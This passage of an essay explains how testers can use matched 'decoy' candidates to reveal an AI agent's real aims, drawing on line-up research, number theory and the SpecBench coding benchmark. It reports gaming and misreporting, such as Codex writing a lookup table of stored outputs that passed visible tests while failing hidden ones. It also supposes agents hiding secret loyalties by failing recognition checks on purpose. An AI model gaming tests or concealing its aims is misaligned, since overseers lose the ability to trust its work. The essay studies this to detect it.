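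Declining to choose is informative only if submitting a faulty function is worse than submitting nothing. If a working function is worth 1 and a faulty one is worth 0, an agent loses nothing by guessing. If a faulty function does enough damage to be worth −2, a guess is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −½, so an agent that serves the user should decline. An agent that wants four passes should still submit a file. A timid agent would also decline, so the tester should check whether the agent will submit a file it knows is correct under the same penalty. An agent that has to submit something can also warn the user that it couldn't check the file.

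### Knowing what failure is and knowing which candidate fails

A gold dealer may know that a bar with a tungsten core is useless to a customer but have no way to see inside it. The dealer knows what counts as failure but cannot tell which of two bars fails, and will choose the gold one half the time.

An apprentice with an ultrasonic probe can tell that one bar returns a quick echo and the other a slow one, but doesn't know which metal produces which. An apprentice who always chooses the same echo will be right about every pair or wrong about every pair, like the taster who sorts Fisher's sugared cups, so the probability of eight correct choices in a row is 1 in 2. The total variation distance is 1 here, but an agent can reach the accuracy in the formula only if it knows which information goes with which candidate.

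A second apprentice knows what the echoes mean but thinks the customer wants a cheap bar for a shop window, and picks the tungsten. So when the tester wants to know whether an agent serves the user, the agent must be able to work out both what the user would count as failure and which candidate fails. An agent with a secret loyalty already knows its own standard, so the purchasing agent that favours a particular government only needs to find out which supplier has ties to that government.

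### Police line-ups

Psychologists have studied how closely to match decoys in police line-ups. Police show a witness one suspect, who may not be the culprit, among several *fillers* who are known to be innocent. If the witness described a man with a beard and only the suspect has one, the witness could pick him from the description alone, so police look for fillers who also fit the description. If the suspect is the culprit, he is the target, the fillers are decoys, the description lists the visible features, and whatever else the witness remembers about him is the extra information. If the fillers were the culprit's identical siblings, even a witness who remembered his face perfectly could not tell them apart.

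Carlson, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Lineup fairness*, tested this with computer-generated faces. In each of 18 rounds, 100 students each saw a face for one second, worked on a word-search puzzle for a minute, and then looked at a line-up of six faces. The studied face, or "culprit", was in half of the line-ups, and the students knew that it might be absent. The six faces differed only in one, two or all three of the eyes, nose and mouth. While studying a face, the students did not know which features would vary in the line-up.

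| Features that varied | Picked the culprit | Picked a filler, culprit present | Picked any face, culprit absent | Discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | 25% | 72% | 0.061 |
| Two | 76% | 16% | 35% | 0.086 |
| Three | 73% | 8% | 19% | 0.088 |

*Discriminability* is how well witnesses separate the guilty from the innocent, apart from their general willingness to pick someone. To measure it, the researchers plotted correct picks against false picks at different levels of confidence and calculated part of the area under the curve. The culprit-absent line-ups had no designated innocent suspect, so the 72%, 35% and 19% are the rates at which witnesses picked any of the six faces. For the curve, the researchers divided these rates by six, giving about 12%, 6% and 3%.

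Even one distinguishing feature helped. Students picked the culprit 65% of the time, compared with 17% for a random pick from six faces. But with only one feature to use, they also picked someone in 72% of the line-ups that did not contain the culprit. A second feature improved discriminability and reduced false picks. A third reduced false picks further but made no significant difference to discriminability.

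The lack of improvement from the third feature does not quite fit the theory the experiment was designed to test. *Diagnostic feature-detection* theory holds that witnesses who see all the faces together notice which features everyone shares, and give more weight to the rest. In the version Carlson and colleagues used, the memory signals from the three features add up, and the predicted separation between guilty and innocent faces rises steadily, from 0.48 to 1 to 1.55 standard deviations.

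The second experiment used real faces and compared two ways of choosing fillers. Online, 1,965 people in the United States watched a video in which a man steals a woman's purse. After a three-minute video on another subject, each person saw one of three kinds of line-up, each with six people. In two kinds, the fillers fitted a description of the thief: a tall white man aged 20 to 30, with short hair and stubble. In the third, they resembled the suspect's photograph. When the thief was present, 57% and 58% of people picked him from the two line-ups based on the description, but only 38% from the one based on his photograph. In that line-up, 45% picked a filler, compared with 23% and 16% in the other two.

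Discriminability was 0.052 with fillers based on the description and 0.037 with fillers based on the suspect. People also picked the innocent suspect more often with description-based fillers, in about 21% of culprit-absent line-ups compared with 16% for suspect-based fillers. One line-up, where 33% picked the innocent suspect, accounted for most of that difference. All the results concern a single thief, and only one set of fillers resembled his photograph. When the researchers analysed the line-ups separately, only two of the four curves for the description method showed a clear advantage.

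Colloff, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing the selection of fillers in police lineups*, explain the effect with a simple model. A face has 20 features, each with five possible settings. The witness remembers all 20 and describes five of them to the police. Every filler has the right setting for those five, and for each of the other 15 has a one-in-five chance of having it, which gives three more on average. A filler therefore matches the witness's memory on 8 features and the culprit matches on all 20. Each feature also adds random noise with a variance of 1, so the total has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. The culprit's advantage, in standard deviations, is

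(20 − 8) / √20 ≈ 2.7

If the police also match the fillers to the culprit on five features that the witness did not mention, a filler matches on 12 features on average, and the advantage falls to 1.8. If they match all 20 features, the advantage is zero. The five described features correspond to the public measure in a decoy test, and the other 15 correspond to the agent's private information. Matching the five described features prevents the witness from picking the culprit from the description alone, and each further match makes the witness's memory less useful.

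According to the model, fillers should fit the description but otherwise look as unlike the suspect as possible. In an experiment, such fillers raised correct picks by about 10% and left false picks of innocent suspects largely unchanged. *Modeling face similarity in police lineups* (2022) makes the same recommendation and proposes that witnesses decide based on how much the memory signal from one face stands out from the signals from the others.

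Colloff and colleagues then chose fillers for line-ups without the culprit by comparing them with the real culprit instead of the innocent suspect, which police could not do, and the result reversed. Fillers who looked unlike the culprit made an innocent suspect stand out as the closest match, so false picks rose along with correct ones and discriminability fell. *Suspect-filler similarity* (2026) reports a similar reversal in two experiments with 4,915 and 1,964 people, where the culprit had a distinctive facial feature. Giving the fillers a similar feature worked better than giving them an exact copy when the innocent suspect's feature only fitted the description, but exact copies worked better when the innocent suspect's feature was identical to the culprit's.

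A tester can apply the same distinction to decoys. The agent has something to recognise when candidates differ in a feature that separates success from failure, but other differences, such as tidier comments, may attract it to a candidate for the wrong reason.

### Contrary results

Not all experiments find that closer matching harms recognition. McKinley and Peterson (2023), in *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity*, preregistered the prediction that the least similar fillers would give the best discriminability. They downloaded 82,028 police photographs, used software to measure the faces, and chose fillers of the suspect's race, sex and age group at four levels of facial similarity. Each of the 406 participants saw 24 line-ups. Discriminability was 0.022 with the least similar fillers, 0.022 with the two middle groups combined and 0.025 with the most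 similar, and none of the differences supported the prediction.

Correct picks rose from 73% with the most similar fillers to 80% with the least similar, but false picks of the innocent suspect also rose, from 4% to 8%. One likely reason is that the least similar fillers made the suspect stand out. When participants picked someone from a line-up with these fillers and no culprit, they chose the innocent suspect 30% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from a fair line-up of six. McKinley and Peterson had matched the fillers on race, sex and age, but not on a witness's description. The task was also easier than a real identification, because the line-up used the same photograph of the culprit that participants had studied.

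Earlier evidence is also mixed. McKinley and Peterson cite two experiments by Tunnicliff and Clark in which the two ways of choosing fillers did about equally well, and a review of nine studies in which very similar fillers reduced picks of innocent suspects without affecting correct picks. *Fast, Sure, and Right?* (2026), a study of 2,644 people, states that making fillers more similar to the suspect than the description requires can improve discriminability.

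Some of this disagreement may come from how well the witnesses remembered the culprit. Carlson and Carlson (2025), in *Eyewitness Identification*, summarise 22 experiments for the US National Institute of Justice. In one of them, less similar fillers improved accuracy, but the benefit was much smaller when witnesses had seen the culprit for longer. A witness who remembers many details can still recognise the culprit when the fillers share some of them.

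The studies also measure fairness and similarity, which researchers often confuse, as *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* points out. A line-up is fair if the suspect does not stand out to someone who has never seen any of its members, while similarity is how much the fillers resemble the suspect. Researchers can test fairness by showing the line-up to people who did not witness the crime. A decoy tester can run the same check with an agent that receives only the visible features and the order of the candidates. If the agent takes the target much more than half the time, something in that information distinguishes the target from the decoy.

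A line-up that passes this check may still contain other clues. Carlson and colleagues asked 28 students who had not seen the video to pick the person who best fitted the description. Of the description-based line-ups without the thief, one scored as the fairest, yet 33% of witnesses later picked the innocent suspect from it. The researchers looked at the photographs again and could not find the reason.

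### Recognising without pointing to the difference

Diagnostic feature-detection theory might suggest that good witnesses look more at the features that differ between the faces. To test this, Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026), in *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?*, tracked the eyes of 100 students. The students studied 12 faces and then saw 12 line-ups, each with one studied face and five fillers. In nine line-ups, the researchers copied the studied person's eyes, nose or mouth onto all the fillers. In the other three, they edited one of each person's own features back onto the face, so that these photographs would also show signs of editing.

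Students who looked longer at the features that differed were no more accurate. The data favoured, by about four to one, a model in which looking at the shared feature had the same effect on accuracy in both kinds of line-up over one in which the effect differed. The students also did not look less at the shared feature as they went on. When asked afterwards about their strategy, 44% did not mention individual features, and some said they had picked whichever face looked most familiar.

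So people may be able to recognise a target without first finding the feature that sets it apart. Pennekamp and colleagues suggest that the students matched whole faces to memory, although attention can shift without eye movement. In a decoy test, then, an agent's failure to explain its choice is weak evidence that it was guessing.

Students were more accurate when everyone in the lineup shared the culprit's feature. This result is harder to reconcile with the theory, because copying the feature onto the fillers should have removed a useful clue. One explanation the researchers offer is that the feature fitted best on the face it came from, so the culprit looked the most natural. If so, matching one feature created a new clue, much as DUD-E's rules for choosing decoys did. But the culprit was always present and the students had to pick someone, so the experiment can't show whether shared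 features would also lead witnesses to pick innocent people.

### Where the comparison with line-ups fails

Witnesses recognise a culprit, while an agent may be able to deduce which candidate is the target. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) legally defines eyewitness identification as testimony from memory by someone who saw the event. A person who did not see the purse theft can't work out who did it by studying six faces. But a coding agent that has never seen either leap-year patch can read both, notice that one is just a list, and infer that it will fail in 2028. The line-up experiments therefore show how matching can take away the information a witness remembers, but not how closely a tester can match two programs before an agent can no longer find the difference.

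Line-ups also differ from decoy tests in what they measure. Researchers assume that a witness in an experiment is trying to pick the culprit, and they measure how well the witness can do it. A decoy test is meant to reveal what the agent is trying to do, so the tester has to establish the agent's ability separately. If witnesses do no better than chance, a psychologist can conclude that they could not recognise the culprit. But if an agent takes the target half the time, the tester does not yet know whether the agent was unable to tell the candidates apart or did not care which one worked.

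Confidence ratings may help separate these possibilities. In the second experiment by Carlson and colleagues, when people picked a suspect with at least 90% confidence, the suspect was the thief at least 85% of the time under both methods of choosing fillers. If an agent says it is sure which patch works and then submits the other one, it probably didn't fail for lack of information. The ratings are less useful if the agent has something to hide, because it can claim to be unsure.

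## Finding and recognising a decoy in practice

A tester who hears that an agent had no way to tell two candidates apart may answer that it could have done so in principle. That phrase has at least five meanings:

1. *The facts settle the difference.* One candidate succeeds and the other fails, whether or not anyone can find out which. This is true of every target and decoy by definition.
2. *The difference follows from what the agent sees.* The text of the two leap-year patches determines which one is right. Four passes each for two sealed files do not.
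3. *Some algorithm decides every such case.* One procedure would eventually give the right answer for any pair of this kind, however long it took.
4. *The computation is affordable.* The agent can work out the answer for this pair with the time, money and tools it has.
5. *This agent has shown the skill.* It has picked the right candidate from comparable pairs when the tester asked it to.

A decoy's existence requires only that the facts determine how it differs from what it imitates. The agent's choice reveals its aims only if the agent also has evidence about that difference and the resources to work out what the evidence implies.

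Whether the tester needs to check separately that the agent can recognise the decoy depends on the result. Suppose the tester wants to know whether a coding agent pursues the user's goal without being told to. If the agent consistently chooses the target, and stray clues can't explain it, its choices show that it can tell the patches apart. If it chooses the target half the time, the tester can check for this ability by giving it similar pairs and explicitly telling it to choose the patch that is right for every year. If it then gets eight out of eight, it can tell the patches apart but didn't use that ability until told to.

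A tester looking for a secret loyalty also doesn't need prior proof that the agent can recognise which supplier has the ties, if the agent consistently picks that supplier. To clear the agent, though, the tester does need evidence of this ability. An agent hiding a loyalty may fail the recognition check on purpose, so a pass is more informative than a fail. Neither detecting a loyalty nor clearing an agent requires an algorithm that decides every case.

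### Squares modulo *N*

An agent could tell some pairs in number theory apart by a known procedure, but the procedure would take too much computation to carry out. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali built an encryption scheme on such pairs in the early 1980s.

Calculating *modulo N* means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *N*. A number *x* is a square modulo *N* if *x* and *y*² have the same remainder for some whole number *y*. Let *N* be the product of two different odd primes, *p* and *q*, and let the candidates be the numbers below *N* that share no factor with it. A candidate meets the hidden objective if it is a square modulo *N*. The only visible feature is its *Jacobi symbol*, which is +1 or −1.

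Someone who knows the primes can find the symbol by scoring *x* as +1 if it is a square modulo *p* and −1 if it isn't, doing the same for *q*, and multiplying the two scores. A number is a square modulo *N* only if it is a square modulo both primes, so every target gets (+1) × (+1) = +1. But a number that is a square modulo neither prime also gets +1, because (−1) × (−1) = +1. For *N* = 21 = 3 × 7, there are twelve candidates.

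| Candidates | Square modulo 3 | Square modulo 7 | Jacobi symbol | Square modulo 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 16 | yes | yes | +1 | yes |
| 5, 17, 20 | no | no | +1 | no |
| 10, 13, 19 | yes | no | −1 | no |
| 2, 8, 11 | no | yes | −1 | no |

So 5 is a decoy for 4. The number 4 is a square because it equals 2², but 5 is not a square modulo 21. If it were, some *y*² would be 5 more than a multiple of 21, and therefore 2 more than a multiple of 3. But every whole number is at most 1 away from a multiple of 3, so its square is either a multiple of 3 or 1 more than a multiple of 3.

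For every *N* of this form, half of the candidates with symbol +1 are squares. If *N* were an odd prime, the symbol would be +1 for the squares and −1 for everything else, so there would be no decoys.

Anyone can compute the symbol without knowing *p* and *q*. Write it as *J*(*x*, *N*). Three rules are enough: replace *x* by its remainder on division by *N*, take out factors of 2 by a fixed formula, and swap two odd numbers, changing the sign only if both leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4. For 5 and 21 this gives

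*J*(5, 21) = *J*(21, 5) = *J*(1, 5) = 1

The numbers shrink quickly, so a computer needs only a fraction of a second even when *N* has hundreds of digits.

Deciding whether *x* is a square takes much longer without the primes. An agent could always find the answer by trying every *y* below *N*. That takes at most 20 tries for *N* = 21, but up to about 10⁶¹⁶ for a 2,048-bit *N*, a common size in cryptography. Someone who knows *p* can raise *x* to the power (*p* − 1)/2 modulo *p*, which gives 1 if *x* is a square modulo *p* and −1 if it isn't. For *x* = 5 and *p* = 7, the result is 5³ = 125, which is 6 modulo 7, or −1. Nobody has published an efficient method that works for large *N* without the factors. Nobody has proved that no such method exists, and one might work without factoring *N*.

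A tester can therefore choose two large primes and give the agent only their product, *N*. The tester makes each target by squaring a random number modulo *N*. To make decoys, the tester draws random numbers until one, *z*, is a square modulo neither prime, which takes about four draws on average, and then multiplies *z* by as many random squares as needed. With *N* = 21 and *z* = 5, the targets 1, 4 and 16 become the decoys 5, 20 and 17, since 80 is 17 modulo 21. In Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme, *N* and *z* are public, and a sender encodes 0 as a random square and 1 as *z* times a random square. Anyone can therefore make decoys, but only the owner of the primes can recognise those made by other people.

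An agent that wants squares and an agent that doesn't care will both take the target about half the time. The accuracy bound for perfect use of information is 100%, since *x* and *N* determine the answer, but no agent limited to published methods can get near it. A tester can still use such pairs to check the test by mixing them with readable ones. If the agent takes the target in far more than half of the unreadable pairs, either something else, such as its place in the list, reveals the target, or the agent has found the factors.

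The tester may also have to convince an auditor that *z* really fails. Revealing the primes would do it, but would make every later pair for that *N* easy. Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff found another way in the 1980s. The auditor secretly tosses a coin, sends either a random square or *z* times a random square, and asks the tester which it was. If *z* is not a square, a tester with the primes always answers correctly. If *z* is a square, the two kinds of number look exactly alike and the tester can only guess. Twenty correct answers in a row would then have a probability of about one in a million. (This simple version assumes an honest auditor, since a dishonest one could send other numbers to find out whether they are squares.)

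### The factoring records of 2026

Anyone who factors *N* can recognise every decoy built on it. RSA encryption also depends on the difficulty of factoring, and its inventors' company published challenge numbers to measure that difficulty. Cook warns in *New RSA number factored* that the numbers' names are confusing, because some give the length in decimal digits and others in bits. RSA-260 has 260 digits (862 bits), while RSA-896 has 896 bits (270 digits).

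RSA-250, an 829-bit number, was the factoring record for six years. Factoring it took about 2,700 core-years (years of computing by one processor core), spread over tens of thousands of machines (Schneier, 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*). Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks these records, puts the work at about 13.5 GPU-years (years of computing by one graphics processor). The site describes the software Lu used as AI-assisted, but Scientific American found that he seemingly used no AI, though it mentions conflicting accounts from Cognition's AI, Devin.

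The record was broken again sixteen days later. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports using Claude to factor RSA-896 on 19 September and gives both factors. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, explains that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors, and that the run took ten days and used about 30 GPU-years of computing. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) attributes the result to the coordination of computing capacity, not to a new algorithm.

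Anyone can easily check the result by multiplying the factors. They end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which ends in the same three digits as RSA-896. A computer can check the remaining digits instantly.

At the start of September, recognising a decoy built on RSA-896 required a harder factorisation than any achieved in public. By the end of the month, an agent could look up the factors instead of doing the 30 GPU-years of work needed to find them. A tester who reuses a well-known *N* therefore relies on nobody else publishing its factors.

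For larger numbers, *Is RSA broken?* extrapolates from the running time of the number field sieve, the method behind these records. The work grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this formula, a 1,024-bit number needs about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, or roughly 900 GPU-years, which a large technology company could afford. A 2,048-bit number needs about 35 billion times as much, or a trillion GPU-years, which would take the 2,048 processors that Weis used at the peak about 500 million years. These are order-of-magnitude estimates because the formula ignores memory and other practical limits, but even a large error would not close the gap between the two sizes. The September records make pairs built on 1,024-bit numbers look unsafe against a rich opponent, but give no such reason to worry about 2,048-bit ones. In November, AI agents at Google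 DeepMind found two ways to make attacks on 1,024-bit keys cheaper, but keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*.

A better algorithm would invalidate the extrapolation, and AI may find one. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies withheld the methods and did not name the algorithms.

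Outsiders have tried to work out which ones from the advice that the US National Security Agency issued a few days earlier. Because the agency still accepts RSA as a stopgap, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that the problem is in 256-bit elliptic curves, which do not depend on factoring. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) concludes from the same advice that AI has probably made no progress on factoring. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reports that two people familiar with the findings told the Financial Times that they did not break 2,048-bit RSA. But *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which the chief executive of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too. That post may reflect caution rather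 than inside knowledge. Most of this evidence suggests that RSA is unaffected, but a tester can safely claim only that no efficient method is public, and should date the claim.

A faster algorithm doesn't always make a computation feasible. Anthropic also published a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, the mathematical structures on which some newer encryption standards are based. Its running time grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than experts had thought possible. But *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such claims, finds that at the sizes in the current standards the algorithm needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible.

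### When the tester has no decoy to offer

A tester who receives a large *N* without its factors can recognise a decoy no better than the agent can. Half of the numbers with symbol +1 are decoys, so a random one has an even chance of being a decoy, but the tester has no way to certify it. Finding a decoy with certainty is therefore as hard as recognising one, with some exceptions. For example, if the tester knows that both prime factors of *N* leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, as 3 and 7 do, then *N* − 1 is always a decoy.

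Sometimes a simple count proves that matching candidates exist without producing any. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns a file into a 256-bit *digest*, which people use to check that a download is the file its publisher released. Suppose the public measure consists of a file's length and digest, and the hidden objective is for the file to be the publisher's original. A different file with the same length and digest is a decoy.

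There are 2²⁵⁷ files of 257 bits but only 2²⁵⁶ digests. At most 2²⁵⁶ − 1 of the files can have a unique digest, because at least one digest must be left for the rest. So more than half of the files share a digest with another file of the same length.

The publisher's file could still have no partner. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, about 14% of 257-bit files have none. For files of ordinary length the chance is negligible, because they far outnumber the possible digests.

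No pair of different files with the same SHA-256 digest appears to be public. In 2024 cryptographers produced such a pair for a weakened version that stops after 31 of the function's 64 steps. For the full function, the general method is to compute digests for about 2¹²⁸ files and look for a repeat, which would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion files a second. This would produce two arbitrary files, neither of them the publisher's. The tester would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to match the publisher's file.

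Finding a usable pair can take decades, as it did for the older function SHA-1. It dates from 1995, and the same counting argument proved from the start that matching files existed. Researchers at the Dutch institute CWI and at Google published the first pair in 2017, after about nine billion billion SHA-1 computations. The two files are PDF documents that look different on the screen, so anyone who has both can easily tell them apart. By contrast, a tester who knows the primes can easily make pairs of numbers that the agent can't tell apart.

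### What Rice's theorem rules out

For coding agents, the candidates are programs. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property depends only on what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't. "Gives the right answer for every year" is such a property, so the theorem seems to imply that nobody can tell good programs from bad ones. The theorem doesn't cover "is shorter than 100 lines", because two programs that compute the same thing can differ in length.

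The proof builds on Turing's result about programs that may never stop. Suppose a checker could tell whether any patch is right for every year. Given any program *M* and an input for it, we could write the following patch:

1. Run *M* on that input and ignore the result.
2. When *M* stops, apply the calendar rule to the year.

If *M* stops, the patch is right for every year. If *M* runs for ever, the patch never answers. The checker's verdict on the patch would therefore reveal whether *M* stops, for any *M*, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. The general proof replaces the calendar rule with any program that has the property. (If a program that never answers has the property too, the same argument works for the opposite property.)

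The theorem concerns a single algorithm that has to handle every program, so it doesn't prevent an agent from deciding about a particular pair. An agent can prove that the patch with the list fails by running it on 2028. The other patch consists of three divisibility checks, which an agent can read and compare with the calendar.

Whether a general algorithm exists is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can settle a particular pair. No algorithm decides every pair of programs, yet an agent can settle the leap-year pair in seconds, and it can't settle a pair of large numbers even though an algorithm decides every such case. For any single pair, a correct algorithm always exists, because either a program that prints "A" or one that prints "B" is right, but this doesn't help an agent that doesn't know which.

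A tester can also choose an objective that the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose a patch succeeds if it gives the right answer within one second for every year from 1 to 9999. The tester can run it on every year in less than three hours and find out whether it succeeds. The time limit also lets the tester reject a patch that never answers. Without a limit, the tester could wait forever without knowing whether an answer was coming.

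Programs and squares differ in whether a target or a decoy is easier to certify. One wrong answer proves that a program is a decoy, but showing that it is right for unlimited inputs takes a proof, which a computer may be able to check. With squares, a single *y* proves that a number is a target, but the tester needs the primes or some other argument to show that a number is a decoy. The tester must certify both members of a pair before using it, because a presumed target that fails or a presumed decoy that succeeds would spoil the comparison.

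Sometimes nobody can yet tell whether a program is a target or a decoy. A patch might apply the calendar rule, except that for any year *n* above 5,040 it adds up all the divisors of *n* and gives the wrong answer if the total reaches *e*^γ × *n* × ln ln *n*, where γ is Euler's constant and *e*^γ is about 1.781. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the total stays below this limit for every such *n* if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is true. The patch is short, finishes on every year and passes all four public tests, but nobody could certify it as a target or a decoy while the hypothesis remained open. Newsroom America reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude in 2026. If that proof is correct, the patch is a target.

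## Hidden tests for coding agents

Anyone can read the two leap-year patches, but coding agents also write programs that are tens of thousands of lines long. Few users will read that much code, so most rely on tests. SpecBench (Zhao et al., May 2026) measures how much better an agent's program does on tests the agent can see than on tests it can't.

The benchmark has 30 tasks. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, which takes about 1,500 lines in the reference solution, and the largest is an operating system kernel, which takes about 110,000. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, each of which exercises one feature. It writes code, runs the tests and revises its work over a limited number of steps. The researchers then run hidden tests that combine the features. The main result for each program is its *gap*:

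gap = percentage of visible tests passed − percentage of hidden tests passed

One task is to build a database that answers SQL queries. Separate visible tests check that it can join two tables, group rows, and filter the groups. A hidden test might join an employees table to a departments table, group the result by a column from one of them, and keep only some of the groups. Agents often wrote separate code for each feature, and the grouping code couldn't find the columns added by the join. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

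That database is a proxy-matched decoy. It has the same visible features as the reference solution, because both pass every visible test, but only the reference solution passes every hidden test. If success means passing all the hidden tests, the visible results don't determine whether a program succeeds.

The agent should also have the information to tell a working database from a broken one. Zhao and colleagues wrote the hidden tests to require nothing beyond the specification, which includes a warning that users will combine the features. An agent that reads the specification can work out that the grouping code needs the joined columns, and can write its own query to check. A particular agent may still lack the skill to write a program that passes all the tests, even though the reference solution shows that such a program exists.

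The compiler task fits this design less well, because 61 of its 299 hidden tests check that the compiler rejects invalid programs, rather than combining features from the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues also ran this task's tests on a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written using a different test suite. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, and nearly all its failures were invalid programs that it accepted. The researchers count this gap as reward hacking, because the other suite contained only valid programs. But an agent that overlooked an untested requirement would produce the same gap.

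### What the figures measure

Agents got nearly full marks on the visible tests, whichever model they used, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. These models are now several releases old, so the gaps may have changed.

The paper's best-known figure is that the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, grows by 28 points (27 in the main text) for every tenfold increase in code size. "Code size" means the length of the reference solution, not the agent's program. It accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

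Zhao and colleagues also report that the worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000. A gap of 100 means that a program passed every visible test and no hidden test. The average reference solution is about nine times as long in the larger group, so the slope of 27 predicts a rise of only about 26 points between the groups. The worst gap rose by 79 points, but a single extreme program can determine a maximum.

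One of the most extreme programs came from the compiler task. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. (Since it failed at least one visible test, it is not an exact match for the reference solution.)

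Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. An outer search program called AIDE chose the table over this compiler because it is designed to pick the version with the best score on the visible tests, the public proxy. Codex did not make that choice, so the evidence about Codex is that it wrote the table.

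### Inability or a different aim

Zhao and colleagues take any positive gap as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests, but their case studies don't support this. They find that deliberate exploits are rare, and they say that the separate pieces of code in the database were not deliberate reward hacking.

Suppose an agent tries to build a working database without gaming the tests. The visible tests show when a single feature fails, so the agent fixes each one and scores 100% on them, but it gets no feedback on combinations of features. Suppose any two features work together with probability 0.7, independently of the other pairs. A hidden test query that combines three features depends on three pairs, so it succeeds with probability 0.7³, or about 34%. The gap between the visible and hidden scores is 66 points, about the same as for the real database, even though this agent didn't game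 the tests. If a more skilled agent raises the probability to 0.95, the hidden score rises to about 86% and the gap falls to 14 points.

This would explain why weaker models, as measured by the general knowledge test MMLU, had larger gaps in SpecBench. It would also explain why larger programs had larger gaps, since they have more features that must work together. But the trend with size also fits an agent that optimises only for the visible score, since a larger program gives it more chances to take shortcuts.

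The gap is not a reliable measure of honesty or quality either. A program that passes no tests has a gap of zero, so it scores better on this measure than the genuine compiler, which had a gap of 10 points.

In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues partly controlled for inability by adding visible tests of combined features. On the database task, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that agents could handle combinations once visible tests covered them. The gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely moved on several others, perhaps because those combinations were too hard. But a new test gives the agent a reason to fix a fault and also helps it find the fault, so even the database result could reflect a change in what the agent was able to do. The gap can also shrink because the agent fails some of the new visible tests, so it is better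 to compare hidden scores.

### Measuring aims relative to ability

Some researchers try to measure *goal-directedness*, how strongly an agent's behaviour tends towards a goal, separately from the agent's ability to reach that goal. Everitt and colleagues proposed such a method in 2025. As Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) describe it in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, the tester estimates an agent's abilities in controlled settings, then computes the best behaviour possible with those abilities and compares it with the agent's actual behaviour.

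A simple version for SpecBench would compare an agent's usual hidden-test score with its score when the tester tells it that combined features matter most. Suppose two agents both usually score 35%, but with the extra instruction one reaches 38% and the other 90%. The first agent's usual score is 92% of what it can achieve, and the second's is 39%. Although both agents have the same gap, inability explains most of it for the first agent but not for the second. This assumes that both agents try their best when told to.

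Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined an agent's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move step by step through a grid with walls to reach a goal square, with the whole grid visible to it. On 7-by-7 grids, 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on 15-by-15 grids. From its moves alone, an observer might conclude that it pursued the goal less strongly on larger grids.

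The researchers trained a small neural network to predict, from the model's internal activity, what each square contained. They then worked out the best moves on this decoded map, which is an estimate of the model's own map of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. Many of the errors may therefore have come from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a weak aim. The figure is only a rough guide. An open square often has two best moves out of four, so some moves will match by chance, and the decoded map fitted the model's moves slightly worse overall than the real grid did.

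When the researchers put a useless key on the grid, 75% of the model's non-optimal moves went towards it. They also built grids with two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them, and the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. This resembles a decoy test, because the model favours one route even though both are the same length. But it may do so because it believes the key will be useful, as keys usually are in games, rather than because it aims to collect keys.

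Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their objections is that the same behaviour fits both a goal and a more detailed version of it, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. An agent whose database passes every hidden test may want a database that works, or may only want one that handles the kinds of query a tester would write.

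The objection is sound, but a decoy test doesn't need a full account of the agent's goal. If the agent consistently prefers the working database, that can rule out its caring only about the visible score, though many other, more detailed goals will still fit. To tell any two of those goals apart, the tester needs another pair of candidates that the two goals would rank differently.

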